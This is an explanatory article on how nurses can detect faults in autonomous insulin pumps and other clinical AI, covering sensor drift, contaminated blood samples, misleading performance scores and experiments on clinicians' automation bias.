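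| | Start | After 6 hours | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | 0 | +3 | +5 |
| Blood sugar on the display | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| True blood sugar | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Insulin rate | 2 units/h | 3 units/h | 4 units/h |
| Separate blood sample | 8, which agrees with the display | 5, a healthy value but 3 below the display | 3, which is dangerously low |
| Patient's condition | No sign of a problem | No sign of a problem | Perhaps sweating, shaking or confusion, but a sedated patient may show nothing |

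After six hours the patient is fine, but the gap between 5 and 8 is the sign of trouble. A nurse who looked only at the blood sample result might feel reassured, because 5 is a healthy blood sugar.

The insulin rate has also risen by half while the displayed blood sugar has stayed level, because it takes more insulin to hold this patient's blood sugar at 5 than at 8. A worsening infection would look the same on the screen, but a blood sample would show about 8 if the infection were the cause and 5 if a sensor error were.

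After ten hours the patient is in danger but may still show no sign of it. *International recommendations for glucose control in adult non diabetic critically ill patients*, published in 2010, warns that sedated or unconscious patients may be unable to describe their symptoms and that staff may miss changes in the heart and circulation. This applies to most patients who would be on such a pump. In the Melbourne study of glucose sensors by Santamaria and colleagues, 97% of patients were on ventilators. Sepsis can also cause sweating and confusion by itself, so a nurse may attribute these signs to the infection.

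### An independent measurement

A separate blood test is the most direct check on the sensor. The most recent guidance on when to do one comes from Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues (2026), in *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*, a panel of 26 specialists. It covers adults in hospital who are not critically ill. The panel recommends a blood test:

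- during the first 24 hours after staff insert a sensor, for example every four to six hours if the patient is not eating;
- when the sensor reads below 3.9 or above 15.0 mmol/L;
- when the reading does not fit the patient's symptoms or condition;
- when the patient is taking something that can interfere with the sensor.

If the sensor reads above 5.6 mmol/L, the panel accepts a difference of up to 20% from the blood test. Below that, it accepts a difference of up to 1.1 mmol/L. If the difference is larger and the model allows recalibration, staff should recalibrate the sensor while blood sugar is stable. If the gap persists, they should replace the sensor or stop using it. Until they know which reading is right, they should act on the lower one, because low blood sugar is the more urgent danger.

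When the display reads 8 mmol/L, the 20% limit is 1.6 mmol/L. In the constructed case, the error passes this limit after a little over three hours. A nurse who tested every four hours would find the fault when true blood sugar was 6, and one who tested every six hours would find it at 5. One who tested once in a 12-hour shift might not find it until blood sugar had fallen to 2.

Two of the panel's triggers would not prompt a test here, because a display of 8 is neither below 3.9 nor above 15.0. After the first day, the nurse might have no prompt to test until the patient became visibly unwell. Testing at fixed times is therefore safer than testing in response to a worrying number. Recalibrating once would correct the display at that moment, but the sensor would continue to drift, so the nurse would need to test again.

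The guidance is stricter for patients in intensive care. *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults*, a 2024 review, reports that most guidelines advise against using sensors when a patient has poor blood flow or is on vasopressors. A patient with sepsis may well have both. Staff in the unit described in *Association of continuous glucose monitoring with in-hospital adverse outcomes* (2026) did use sensors in such patients, but confirmed the reading with a blood test before changing treatment. They did the same for patients with marked swelling or rapidly changing blood sugar.

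That rule would be hard to apply to an autonomous pump, which may change treatment every few minutes. As a compromise for their insulin calculator, Giovannetti and colleagues let sensor readings guide the infusion, but only within a protocol that validated the readings against bedside blood tests.

Most of these concerns apply to sensors under the skin. The pump in the SAM scenario would instead measure blood from a tube in a large vein, according to Sujan and colleagues. Poor blood flow in the skin should matter less with this design, but contamination of the blood sample could matter more.

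### When the blood sample is wrong too

A blood sample is a useful check only if the fault it is meant to detect does not also affect the sample. In intensive care, nurses usually take blood from the arterial line used to measure blood pressure. A bag of flush fluid, which should be saline, keeps the line from clotting. If the bag contains glucose, some can get into the sample and make the measured glucose too high.

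A 2022 investigation by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, describes the case of Keith, a 66-year-old in critical care with sepsis. While staff were dealing with several urgent problems, a nurse mistakenly connected a bag of 10% glucose to his arterial line. His recorded blood sugar rose from 3.5 to 19.9 in about an hour. Staff had a reasonable explanation for the rise, because he had just received glucose for low blood sugar and sepsis often raises blood sugar. After five high readings they started insulin, which ran for about eight hours.

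At around seven the next morning, a doctor inserted a dialysis line and the nurse offered to test the blood from it. This independent sample showed low blood sugar. But the doctor and nurse were checking the oxygen level to confirm that the line was in a vein, and neither noticed the glucose result. The nurse on the next shift found the wrong bag during routine safety checks.

So a second measurement helps only if someone compares it with the reading that determines the dose. An autonomous pump that took its readings from Keith's arterial line would probably have started insulin sooner than the staff did, since the unit's protocol called for insulin after two high readings.

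A second sample from the same line can repeat the error. *A cautionary case history* describes a fatal case in which staff found severe low blood sugar and stopped the insulin. They then took blood from the arterial line and got a glucose reading of 10.6, but the line's flush bag contained 5% glucose. The patient had spent about three hours with too little glucose reaching the brain, and died nine days later.

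Drawing off more blood before taking the sample does not reliably prevent contamination. The UK medicines regulator's *Glucose solutions* (2023) cites a study in which staff discarded five times the volume of fluid in the tube and the sample was still contaminated. The regulator advises staff to use only saline as the flush, in a pressure bag with a clear panel so that they can always read the label. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Arterial line blood sampling; preventing hypoglycaemic brain injury*, currently under review, also recommends saline.

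Keith's nurse and doctor thought a finger-prick test would have been the only way to confirm his blood sugar. But *Accuracy of blood-glucose measurements using glucose meters and arterial blood gas analyzers*, a 2013 systematic review, found that bedside meters are less accurate in patients with unstable circulation or an insulin infusion, and advises doctors not to rely on them in these patients. A better check is to take blood from a different vessel, away from any glucose infusion, and test it in a laboratory or a blood gas analyser. If a finger-prick test is the only quick option, it would probably still distinguish a blood sugar of 3 from one of 8, even if it was too imprecise for setting a dose.

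### What the dose can show

Between blood tests, the insulin rate can tell the nurse more than the blood sugar reading, which the pump holds on target.

The nurse can start by comparing the dose with what this patient should need, given their weight, feed, illness and earlier doses. If the pump has adapted to the patient, a dose that differs from the unit's usual protocol may be appropriate, so there is reason to take a blood sample before overriding the pump. The patient's history can also make a blood sugar reading doubtful. Keith, for example, had impaired liver function, and two people later told HSSIB that high blood sugar would be unusual in such a patient.

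The direction of the dose narrows down the cause:

- **The dose rises and blood sugar stays level.** The sensor may be drifting upwards, or the patient may be getting sicker.
- **The dose rises and blood sugar rises too.** The insulin may not be reaching the patient, or the patient may be responding to it much less.
- **The dose falls and blood sugar stays level.** The patient may be recovering or receiving less food. The syringe may also be too strong, or the sensor may be reading too low.

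*Subcutaneous sensor-augmented insulin pump therapy in a 510-g preterm infant with hyperglycemia*, a 2026 case report, gives an example of the second pattern. The baby's blood sugar rose from 13.2 to 16.1 mmol/L although staff kept increasing the insulin. They suspected a blockage, replaced the catheter and confirmed the blockage. The baby's blood sugar later fell to 2.2 mmol/L without any visible signs.

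A dose at its limit needs attention even if the pump is following its rules. A member of the education staff gave Sujan and colleagues an example in which the planned insulin rate is 1 or 2 ml an hour and the protocol goes up to 4. The rate reaches 4, but 15 minutes later blood sugar is still 25. The staff member asked whether the pump should go to 6, then 8, then 12, and at what point it should detect that something else is wrong. A unit could set its own rule for prompting nurses, for example to test the patient's blood and check the line whenever the dose doubles without a known cause.

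The nurse also needs to look at several hours of readings and doses together. If both keep swinging up and down, the controller may be overreacting. A single check can miss this, because a swinging reading is briefly on target each time it crosses the target level.

A trace can also be too flat. Real readings vary slightly, so a long run of identical values suggests that the signal has frozen, and the nurse should check the time of the latest reading. This check would not catch the drifting sensor, because its readings would still vary normally around 8. If the pump controls blood pressure, unusually low, rounded peaks in the arterial waveform may mean that an air bubble or kink is distorting the signal.

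### The line, the syringe and recent changes

Some faults are easier to see at the bedside than on a chart. The nurse can follow the tube from the syringe to the vein, looking for leaks, kinks and closed clamps, and check the drug and concentration on the syringe label. Shared tubing is another risk. *Continuous insulin administration via complex central venous catheter infusion tubing* (2012) examined low blood sugar in patients who received insulin and several other drugs through the same central line. It raises the concern that such tubing can deliver an unintended burst of insulin. This might happen if a nurse speeds up another drug, which then pushes along the insulin already in the tube.

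The nurse should then ask what has changed since the pump last gave the right dose. Stopping a feed or reducing steroids lowers the need for insulin, and Olsen and colleagues list failure to respond to such changes as a risk factor for low blood sugar. A new drug can affect the sensor itself. High doses of paracetamol, vitamin C and hydroxyurea can distort readings from some sensors, and many other hospital drugs have not been tested for this. Severe anaemia, acidosis and pressure on the sensor can also make readings inaccurate.

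Each check can miss faults that another would catch:

| Check | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sample from another site | Sensor drift; a contaminated arterial line | Drift that starts after the test; a leak or wrong concentration for which the pump has adjusted the dose |
| Dose compared with this patient's expected need | Drift; leaks; wrong concentration; unusual dosing by a learned system | Faults that produce a dose the illness could explain |
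| Dose climbing or at its limit | Leaks and blockages; drift; worsening illness | Small faults; it also leaves the cause uncertain |
| Repeated swings | A controller that overreacts; delayed readings | Steady errors, including drift |
| Unusually flat trace | A frozen signal | Drift with normal variation |
| Line, syringe and flush bag | Leaks; kinks; the wrong drug or fluid | A syringe whose contents do not match its label; sensor and software faults |
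| Recent changes in feed, drugs or condition | A patient who has left the design envelope; a dose that will soon be wrong | Changes that nobody recorded or mentioned |

### Why a good performance score can hide a bad sensor

Researchers commonly judge closed-loop systems by how close the readings stay to the target. A hospital choosing a pump will see these scores, and a pump could also calculate them for each patient. They start from the performance error of each reading:

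performance error = (measured value − target) ÷ target × 100%

*Computer-controlled closed-loop norepinephrine infusion system for automated control of mean arterial pressure*, a study in dogs, gives the usual definitions:

- **Median performance error** is the middle value when all the errors are in order. It shows whether readings tend to be above or below target.
- **Median absolute performance error** is the middle value after removing the minus signs. It shows the typical distance from target, whichever side the readings fall on.
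- **Wobble** is the middle distance between the individual errors and the median performance error. It shows how much the readings vary.

Suppose the drifting sensor gives these five readings at a time when it is 5 mmol/L too high. The target is 8.

| Reading | Display | Error from display | True blood sugar | Error from true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0% | 3.0 | −62.5% |
| 2 | 8.4 | +5% | 3.4 | −57.5% |
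| 3 | 7.6 | −5% | 2.6 | −67.5% |
| 4 | 8.8 | +10% | 3.8 | −52.5% |
| 5 | 8.2 | +2.5% | 3.2 | −60% |

The display errors, in order, are −5%, 0%, +2.5%, +5% and +10%, so the median performance error is +2.5%. Without their signs, they are 0%, 2.5%, 5%, 5% and 10%, so the median absolute performance error is 5%. The signed errors differ from +2.5% by 0, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 7.5 percentage points, so the wobble, which is the median of these differences, is 2.5%.

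| | From the display | From true blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Median performance error | +2.5% | −60% |
| Median absolute performance error | 5% | 60% |
| Wobble | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The displayed readings give an excellent score. For comparison, Felippe and colleagues report median absolute errors of 3% to 5% for the best blood pressure systems they reviewed. Yet the patient's blood sugar is dangerously low at all five readings. The sensor error shifts every value by the same amount, so wobble is the same in both columns. Wobble alone would therefore not reveal the fault, even if it were calculated from accurate blood tests.

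A fourth measure, divergence, shows whether the absolute error is growing or shrinking. If the pump calculates divergence from its own sensor, the value will stay near zero throughout the drift.

Medians can also hide a short emergency even when the sensor is accurate. If reading 3 were a true 3.0 instead of 7.6, its error would be −62.5%, but all three scores would stay the same. Felippe and colleagues make the same point about blood pressure, where a low median error can hide occasional dangerous readings. A hospital has to compare the pump's readings with separate blood tests to find a faulty sensor. It also needs to know the lowest value and how long it lasted, so that it can find short emergencies.

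### A wrong decision and a bad outcome

After six hours in the constructed case, the pump is giving the wrong dose but the patient is well. A patient can also come to harm even though the dose was sound when the pump chose it. Suppose an accurate sensor reads 9, the feed is running, and the pump raises the insulin slightly, as a careful nurse would. Twenty minutes later the feeding tube comes out, and the patient's blood sugar falls to 3.5.

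To judge a dose fairly, staff need to ask whether the reading was accurate and whether the dose suited the patient, given what anyone could have known at the time. If only the nurse knew that the feed was about to stop, the software may have worked correctly, but the dose was still wrong and the nurse could have prevented it.

The same flush-fluid mistake can have very different outcomes. Keith's brain scan showed no damage from the abnormal blood sugar, but a coroner found that the same mistake contributed to the death of a 57-year-old woman, which is why HSSIB began its investigation.

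Staff should therefore report a wrong dose even if the patient is fine. They may not be doing this now. HSSIB surveyed members of two professional bodies, and 101 of the 138 who replied had experienced or heard of the wrong flush fluid being used in an arterial line. People who had seen the problem may have been more likely to reply. Even so, a search covering a full year of reports to the medicines regulator found no relevant ones.

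### How far can a nurse rely on worry?

An intensive care nurse told Sujan and colleagues that when doses go up and down automatically, "sometimes it isn't just numbers. It's what you're looking at." The nurse said they could look at a patient and know that the day would end badly. They also doubted that an autonomous pump would save much time, because nurses check pumps while assessing the patient anyway.

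There is good evidence that this kind of judgement is informative. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed research from general wards, where nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition before routine measurements show it. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign*, measured how accurate nurses' worry was. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, nurses on four wards at a US hospital scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of the shift and whenever it changed.

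Nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who did not know the scores confirmed 77% of them. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for more experienced nurses. On an average day, 0.15% of patients needed a transfer to intensive care. The risk of transfer was 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a score of 4 alone.

Patients with a high score were about 17 times as likely to go to intensive care the next day, but more than 97% of them still did not. Some may have avoided it because the nurse called for help. The 77% figure covers only the cases that nurses flagged, so it does not show how many deteriorations they missed.

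A much larger trial tested CONCERN, software that makes nurses' concern visible to other staff. It infers how worried nurses are from patterns in their record-keeping, such as more frequent checks on a patient, and calculates a risk score every hour. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the software, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or about one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* (2025) adds that the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than usual methods, and that patients it monitored were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care.

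The trial is strong evidence that nurses' behaviour contains information that can save lives if other staff act on it. It is weaker evidence for intuition alone, because nurses in the comparison units presumably had the same worries without the software. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) notes that nurses struggle to justify their concern when vital signs have not changed. In the study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues, nurses who raised a patient's score to 4 called a doctor or other clinician 98% of the time, but someone came to the bedside in only 43% of cases.

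None of this research tested whether nurses can sense that a pump is behaving wrongly. In the constructed case, a nurse would have nothing to sense at six hours because the patient is still well. At ten hours, an experienced nurse might feel uneasy, but sedation could hide the signs.

Experience can also mislead nurses. Keith's care team had often seen high blood sugar in patients with severe sepsis, and HSSIB found that this made them less likely to suspect the sample when his readings were falsely high. A worried nurse has good reason to take an independent blood sample straight away, especially as the test is quick and provides a number to show a doctor. Nurses should still do the scheduled test when they aren't worried.

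## How often do clinicians notice a wrong AI, and why do they miss it?

Nobody has measured how often nurses notice that an autonomous infusion pump is giving the wrong dose. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other clinical AI, in which researchers showed nurses or doctors AI output, some of it wrong, and recorded how they responded. The nurses and doctors missed between about one in six and about four in five of the wrong outputs, depending on the task and the people.

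### Nurses judging which patients were in danger

One of the largest of these experiments tested whether nurses could tell which patients were heading for an emergency. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses took part. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10.

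Every case came with a display of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. The participants worked under four conditions:

- the display alone;
- the display and an AI prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- the display and AI annotations that highlighted the relevant data;
- the display with both the prediction and the annotations.

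*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers' essay in AI Frontiers, gives the main results. Compared with working without AI, nurses did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The university's release gives these figures as 50% to 60% better and over 100% worse.

The fall can exceed 100% because the researchers compared the change in nurses' concern with how well nurses working without AI could tell emergency patients from other patients. For example, if nurses without AI gave emergency patients an average score of 7 and other patients an average of 4 (invented scores), the gap of 3 points would count as 100%, and a fall of more than 3 points would be more than 100%.

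| Effect of the AI on an emergency patient's score | New score | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 60% better (up 1.8 points) | 8.8 | The patient stands out more clearly |
| 100% worse (down 3 points) | 4.0 | The patient looks no worse than a stable one |
| 120% worse (down 3.6 points) | 3.4 | The patient looks safer than a stable one |

When the AI's predictions were the most misleading in the experiment, the average nurse could no longer tell the two groups apart, and sometimes got them backwards. This does not mean that nurses made twice as many mistakes or that every nurse believed the AI. A tool that made such predictions only rarely could still have a good average score, so the team wants hospitals to look separately at cases where the AI does well and cases where it fails.

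The nurses had the information they needed to disagree with the AI. The vital signs were on the same screen, and nurses without AI had easily judged some of the patients for whom the predictions were misleading. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone helped and harmed in the same way as predictions, but less strongly.

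This is strong evidence that a number presented confidently on a screen can make a nurse miss what they would otherwise have seen, but weaker evidence about experienced intensive care nurses. Only 12 participants had a licence, and they were all rating concern about patients they could not visit, whereas a nurse on a unit could have walked over to the bed.

### Nurses and doctors judging wounds

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, asked 223 doctors and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around wounds was macerated (softened and damaged by moisture). They first worked alone and then with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong. In the second phase, the odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with a wrong one.

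Multiplying the odds of being right by ten raises accuracy by a smaller factor. For example, if clinicians are right half the time with wrong advice, their odds of being right are 1 to 1. Ten times that is 10 to 1, or 91% accuracy. Overall, introducing the AI had no clear effect on accuracy, because correct recommendations raised it and wrong ones lowered it.

*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, a related report from the same group, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, shows how often 210 people, 133 of them nurses, agreed with wrong advice. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers had not told participants that this could happen. Nurses agreed with the wrong recommendations 39% of the time and doctors 38%, counting each "not sure" as half an agreement.

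The AI did not cause all of those errors. In another study by this group, cited in Tajima's *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026), people judged about 79% of wound images correctly, so they would have got roughly a fifth wrong without any misleading advice. The images were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary misdiagnosis explains a good part of the 39%. The right answer is also less certain for a wound image than for a calculation. *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care* (Busch, Kücking and Hübner) reports only moderate agreement between clinicians on maceration, with a score of 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

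Knowing the subject helped people reject wrong advice. Those with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% of those without it. People who thought the system more useful were more likely to accept its mistakes. It is less clear whether profession matters. The earlier report found that doctors resisted wrong advice better than nurses after adjustment for other factors, but the 2026 analysis found no significant effect of profession on accuracy.

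Morey and his colleagues are more doubtful about experience, writing in their essay that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The two positions are compatible if skill at the particular task protects people, since a long career does not guarantee that skill. For a pump, the relevant skill would be knowing how this kind of patient responds to insulin.

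### Intensive care doctors judging doses

The experiment closest to supervising an autonomous pump tested doctors. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, placed 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated unit with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, which the researchers had made up. For two of the six patients, the recommendation was dangerous, calling for far too much or too little of one or both treatments.

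The researchers then asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the dangerous doses and 29% of the safe ones. If asking for a senior or second opinion also counts as catching the error, the figure for dangerous doses rises to 92%.

These doctors had advantages that a nurse supervising a pump would often lack. They had just examined the patient and chosen their own dose, they had no time pressure, and the dangerous doses were extreme. The sensor fault in the earlier constructed case, which raised insulin from 2 to 3 units an hour over six hours, would be much harder to spot, and staff would probably catch fewer than 83% of faults like it.

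Eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more when its recommendation was dangerous, but they didn't look more at the monitor or the chart. They seem to have compared the dose with the impression they already had of the patient, without rechecking the evidence. The researcher playing the nurse also tried to persuade each doctor to accept one dangerous dose, and two junior doctors agreed.

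### Radiologists who had learned to trust the AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes the experiment that produced the lowest figures, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

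When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly dropped from 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists did better, dropping from 82% to 46%, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Share of output that was wrong | Response to wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive care doctors | Doses for sepsis | 2 in 6 | Would stop 83% |
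| Kücking and colleagues | 133 nurses | Wound photographs | 3 in 6 | Avoided about 61% |
| Dratsch's team, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | Mammograms | 12 in 40, after ten correct | Rated 20% to 46% correctly, depending on experience |

An absurd dose is easier to reject than a slightly wrong category on a mammogram, which probably explains much of the spread in the results. Clinicians also miss AI errors outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, a review about AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. As a result, patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of the cases.

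### When does supervision reduce errors?

Catching wrong doses is only half of the job. A supervisor who also stops correct doses can do more harm than good. A short formula shows how the two balance. It uses four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- A is the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of its decisions that are right.
- h is the share of wrong decisions that staff override.
- f is the share of right decisions that staff override by mistake.
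- p is the staff's own accuracy once they have taken over.

Start with the AI's wrong decisions, which make up 1 − A of the total. Staff put one right only if they override it and then choose correctly, which happens with probability h × p. The rest stay wrong. Now take the AI's right decisions, which make up A of the total. One of these turns into an error if staff override it and then choose badly, with probability f × (1 − p). Adding the two gives:

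team error = (1 − A)(1 − hp) + A × f × (1 − p)

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and staff are right 80% of the time. If staff override half of the AI's errors and only 5% of its correct decisions, the combined error rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 6.9%. That is lower than the error rate of the AI alone (10%) or the staff alone (20%). But if staff override half of all the AI's decisions, the error rate rises to 15%, and the hospital would have fewer errors if staff never overrode the AI.

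The table also applies the dosing experiment's rates, 83% and 29%, and shows the results for a better AI. Staff accuracy is 80% throughout.

| AI accuracy | Wrong decisions overridden (h) | Right decisions overridden (f) | Error of AI alone | Error with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 10% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| 90% | 83% | 29% | 10% | 8.6% |
| 99% | 50% | 5% | 1% | 1.6% |
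| 99% | 83% | 29% | 1% | 6.1% |

With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same staff who used to reduce errors now add to them. There are so few errors to catch that even a 5% rate of mistaken overrides outweighs the benefit. Supervision reduces the total number of errors only when:

h ÷ f > A(1 − p) ÷ ((1 − A)p)

Staff need to be a little over twice as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one when the AI is 90% accurate, and about 25 times as likely when it is 99% accurate.

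A very accurate pump may still need a supervisor, because the formula counts every error equally. A missed insulin overdose can kill, while replacing a good dose with a slightly worse one may do no harm. If each uncorrected AI error is weighted ten times as heavily as a mistaken override, the supervisor in the fourth row becomes useful again, lowering the weighted error rate from 0.100 to 0.070. Several doses may also be acceptable for the same patient, so a doctor who stops a safe dose may well choose another safe one. The formula also assumes that staff are equally accurate in both situations, although a case the AI gets wrong may be hard for people too.

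Checking a separate blood test before overriding the pump helps nurses catch more wrong doses and avoid needless changes to correct ones.

Trusting AI too little is also a problem. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) concluded that rejecting good advice did more damage than accepting bad advice. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, 27% tended to trust AI alerts too much and 32% tended to resist them. The survey recorded only what nurses said they would do, but it suggests that one unit could have both problems, and that telling everyone to be more sceptical would help some nurses and make others worse supervisors.

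Sujan and colleagues noted in 2022 that the few evaluations of healthcare AI in real use generally found that people and AI together improved less than tests on past data had suggested. The balance between the two kinds of mistake may also help explain this difference.

### Tajima's accuracy threshold

Tajima, a nursing researcher in Japan, used a simulation to estimate how accurate an AI must be before nurses can safely rely on it. The main version of the model is simple:

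error = reliance × (1 − A)

For a new nurse on a complex task, the AI's accuracy had to be at least 0.89 to keep predicted errors below 10%, or 0.78 to keep them below 20%. For a nurse with ten years' experience on a simple task, the minimums were 0.81 and 0.54.

The 0.89 accuracy threshold mostly restates the target of an error rate below 10%. In the model, new nurses follow about 94% of the AI's recommendations at that accuracy. People who follow almost every recommendation make almost the same errors as the AI, so their error rate can be below 10% only if the AI's is not much above 10%.

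Tajima's data have little to do with nursing. Tajima used nine data points from three experiments to estimate how reliance changes with accuracy. In the experiments, 3,502 people recruited online predicted whether speed daters would want to see each other again. They had no clinical training, and no patient depended on their answers. Tajima chose the effects of experience and task complexity on theoretical grounds and describes the thresholds as illustrative.

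In the speed-dating data, reliance on the AI rose by only about 2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in its accuracy. If nurses supervising pumps behave the same way, they will follow a poor system almost as often as a good one.

Tajima also tested a version of the model in which staff can make mistakes after overriding the AI. This version is the same as the team-error formula with h equal to f, which means that staff override right and wrong decisions equally often because they cannot tell them apart. When Tajima instead let clinicians catch more of the wrong recommendations, the accuracy needed for the 20% target fell from 0.78 to as low as 0.52. Whether a nurse can supervise an AI safely therefore depends both on the AI's accuracy and on how well the nurse can tell its good decisions from its bad ones.

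### Rare failures and growing trust

In the three experiments in the table of catch rates, between 30% and 50% of the test recommendations were wrong. A pump fit for a ward would fail rarely, and rare failures are harder to catch.

If the dose were wrong at 1 check in every 100, 1,000 checks would include 10 wrong doses and 990 correct ones. A nurse as suspicious as the doctors in the dosing experiment would suspect about 8 of the wrong doses and 287 of the correct ones, so only about 3% of the nurse's suspicions would be justified. After weeks of testing blood and finding nothing wrong, most people would reasonably become less suspicious.

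Success also builds trust directly. In the mammogram experiment, participants saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, while a nurse might see an insulin pump dose correctly for months. Kücking and colleagues cite research outside healthcare in which high reliability and long experience with a system increased trust and made people worse at monitoring it. In the insulin simulation by Rosen and colleagues, the nurses who used the insulin protocol most often at work also reported the most trust in the automated version, but that group had only three nurses, so this is weak evidence at most. Chalumuri and colleagues repeat a broader concern that closed-loop devices may give caregivers a false sense of security.

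People may also notice evidence that a machine is wrong and still believe the machine. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital patient whose doctor ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. The medication record was correct, but the automated dispensing cabinet displayed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed the difference but assumed the cabinet was right. By the next morning the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

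The nurse in this case noticed the error but did not stop it. PSQH lists two habits that could explain such decisions. People tend to choose the option that takes the least mental effort, especially when they are busy, and they often assume that a machine's analysis is better than their own. That assumption will often be correct for a pump that adapts to each patient, so a nurse who sees an odd dose has to consider that the pump may be responding to something the nurse has missed.

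### Competing work

Automation bias gets worse under time pressure and heavy workload, according to the US health research agency AHRQ. The agency also notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' mental effort, but it does so only if clinicians check its output less carefully than they would do the work themselves.

The ward system described earlier calculated a new rate every 12 minutes, or 60 times in a 12-hour shift. In the simulation by Rosen and colleagues, each calculation with the manual protocol took an average of 83 seconds. At that speed, a nurse would spend 83 minutes a shift checking every rate, compared with about 17 minutes adjusting the dose by hand every hour. No nurse could supervise the pump by redoing all its work, so nurses have to check a sample of the rates and will miss some wrong doses between checks.

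The nurse in the SAM interviews pointed out that nurses already check pumps while they assess the patient. This lets them notice when the dose does not fit the patient's condition. But nurses have no separate time for the pump check, so when a patient's breathing suddenly gets worse, the nurse focuses on the breathing and may give the insulin pump no more than a glance.

If a hospital cut back on bedside visits because it had an autonomous pump, nurses would have fewer chances to check the pump and to observe the patient, and they need to observe the patient to make sense of what they find when they check the pump.

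### Losing track of the patient

A nurse can judge a dose only by comparing it with some idea of what the patient needs. The doctors in the dosing experiment formed that idea before they saw the AI's recommendation. A nurse who supervises a pump may see its dose without having had to work one out first.

The nurse may know the current rate without knowing that it has changed, as in the earlier example of a dose that tripled overnight. The University of York lists situation awareness, automation bias and handover among the human problems that designers of an autonomous infusion pump may need to consider.

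Morey and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their experiment. Their follow-up analyses suggested that the AI's output had changed how the nurses thought about the patient, and that the nurses had not consciously handed the decision to the AI. If so, telling nurses to "stay alert" would do little, because an alert nurse can still start from a mistaken view of the patient.

### The trouble with blaming complacency

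Morey's team found no sign that lack of effort explained their results, though people often call these misses complacency, a word that suggests the nurse could easily have looked and did not bother. The wound experiment deliberately removed time pressure and heavy workload, and nurses still agreed with 39% of the wrong advice.

Many nurses and safety specialists object that the word also protects the wrong people. The nurse-researcher Jeannine Blake argues that mistakes are inevitable and that devices must allow for them. She adds that human factors specialists have long advised against relying mainly on training to prevent errors in using a device. Staffing is part of the same complaint. Scientific American reports that nurses in California and New York City have demonstrated against unregulated algorithmic tools, arguing that hospitals invest in AI while bedside care remains dangerously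 short-staffed.

The objection is especially persuasive for pumps. Suppose a sensor drifts, the display shows a steady blood sugar of 8, and the nurse is looking after a second patient because a colleague is off sick. An investigation that blamed the nurse's complacency would leave the sensor, the display and the rota unchanged, and the next nurse would probably miss the next fault. In the Dilantin case, the cabinet was already showing the wrong drug when the nurse reached it.

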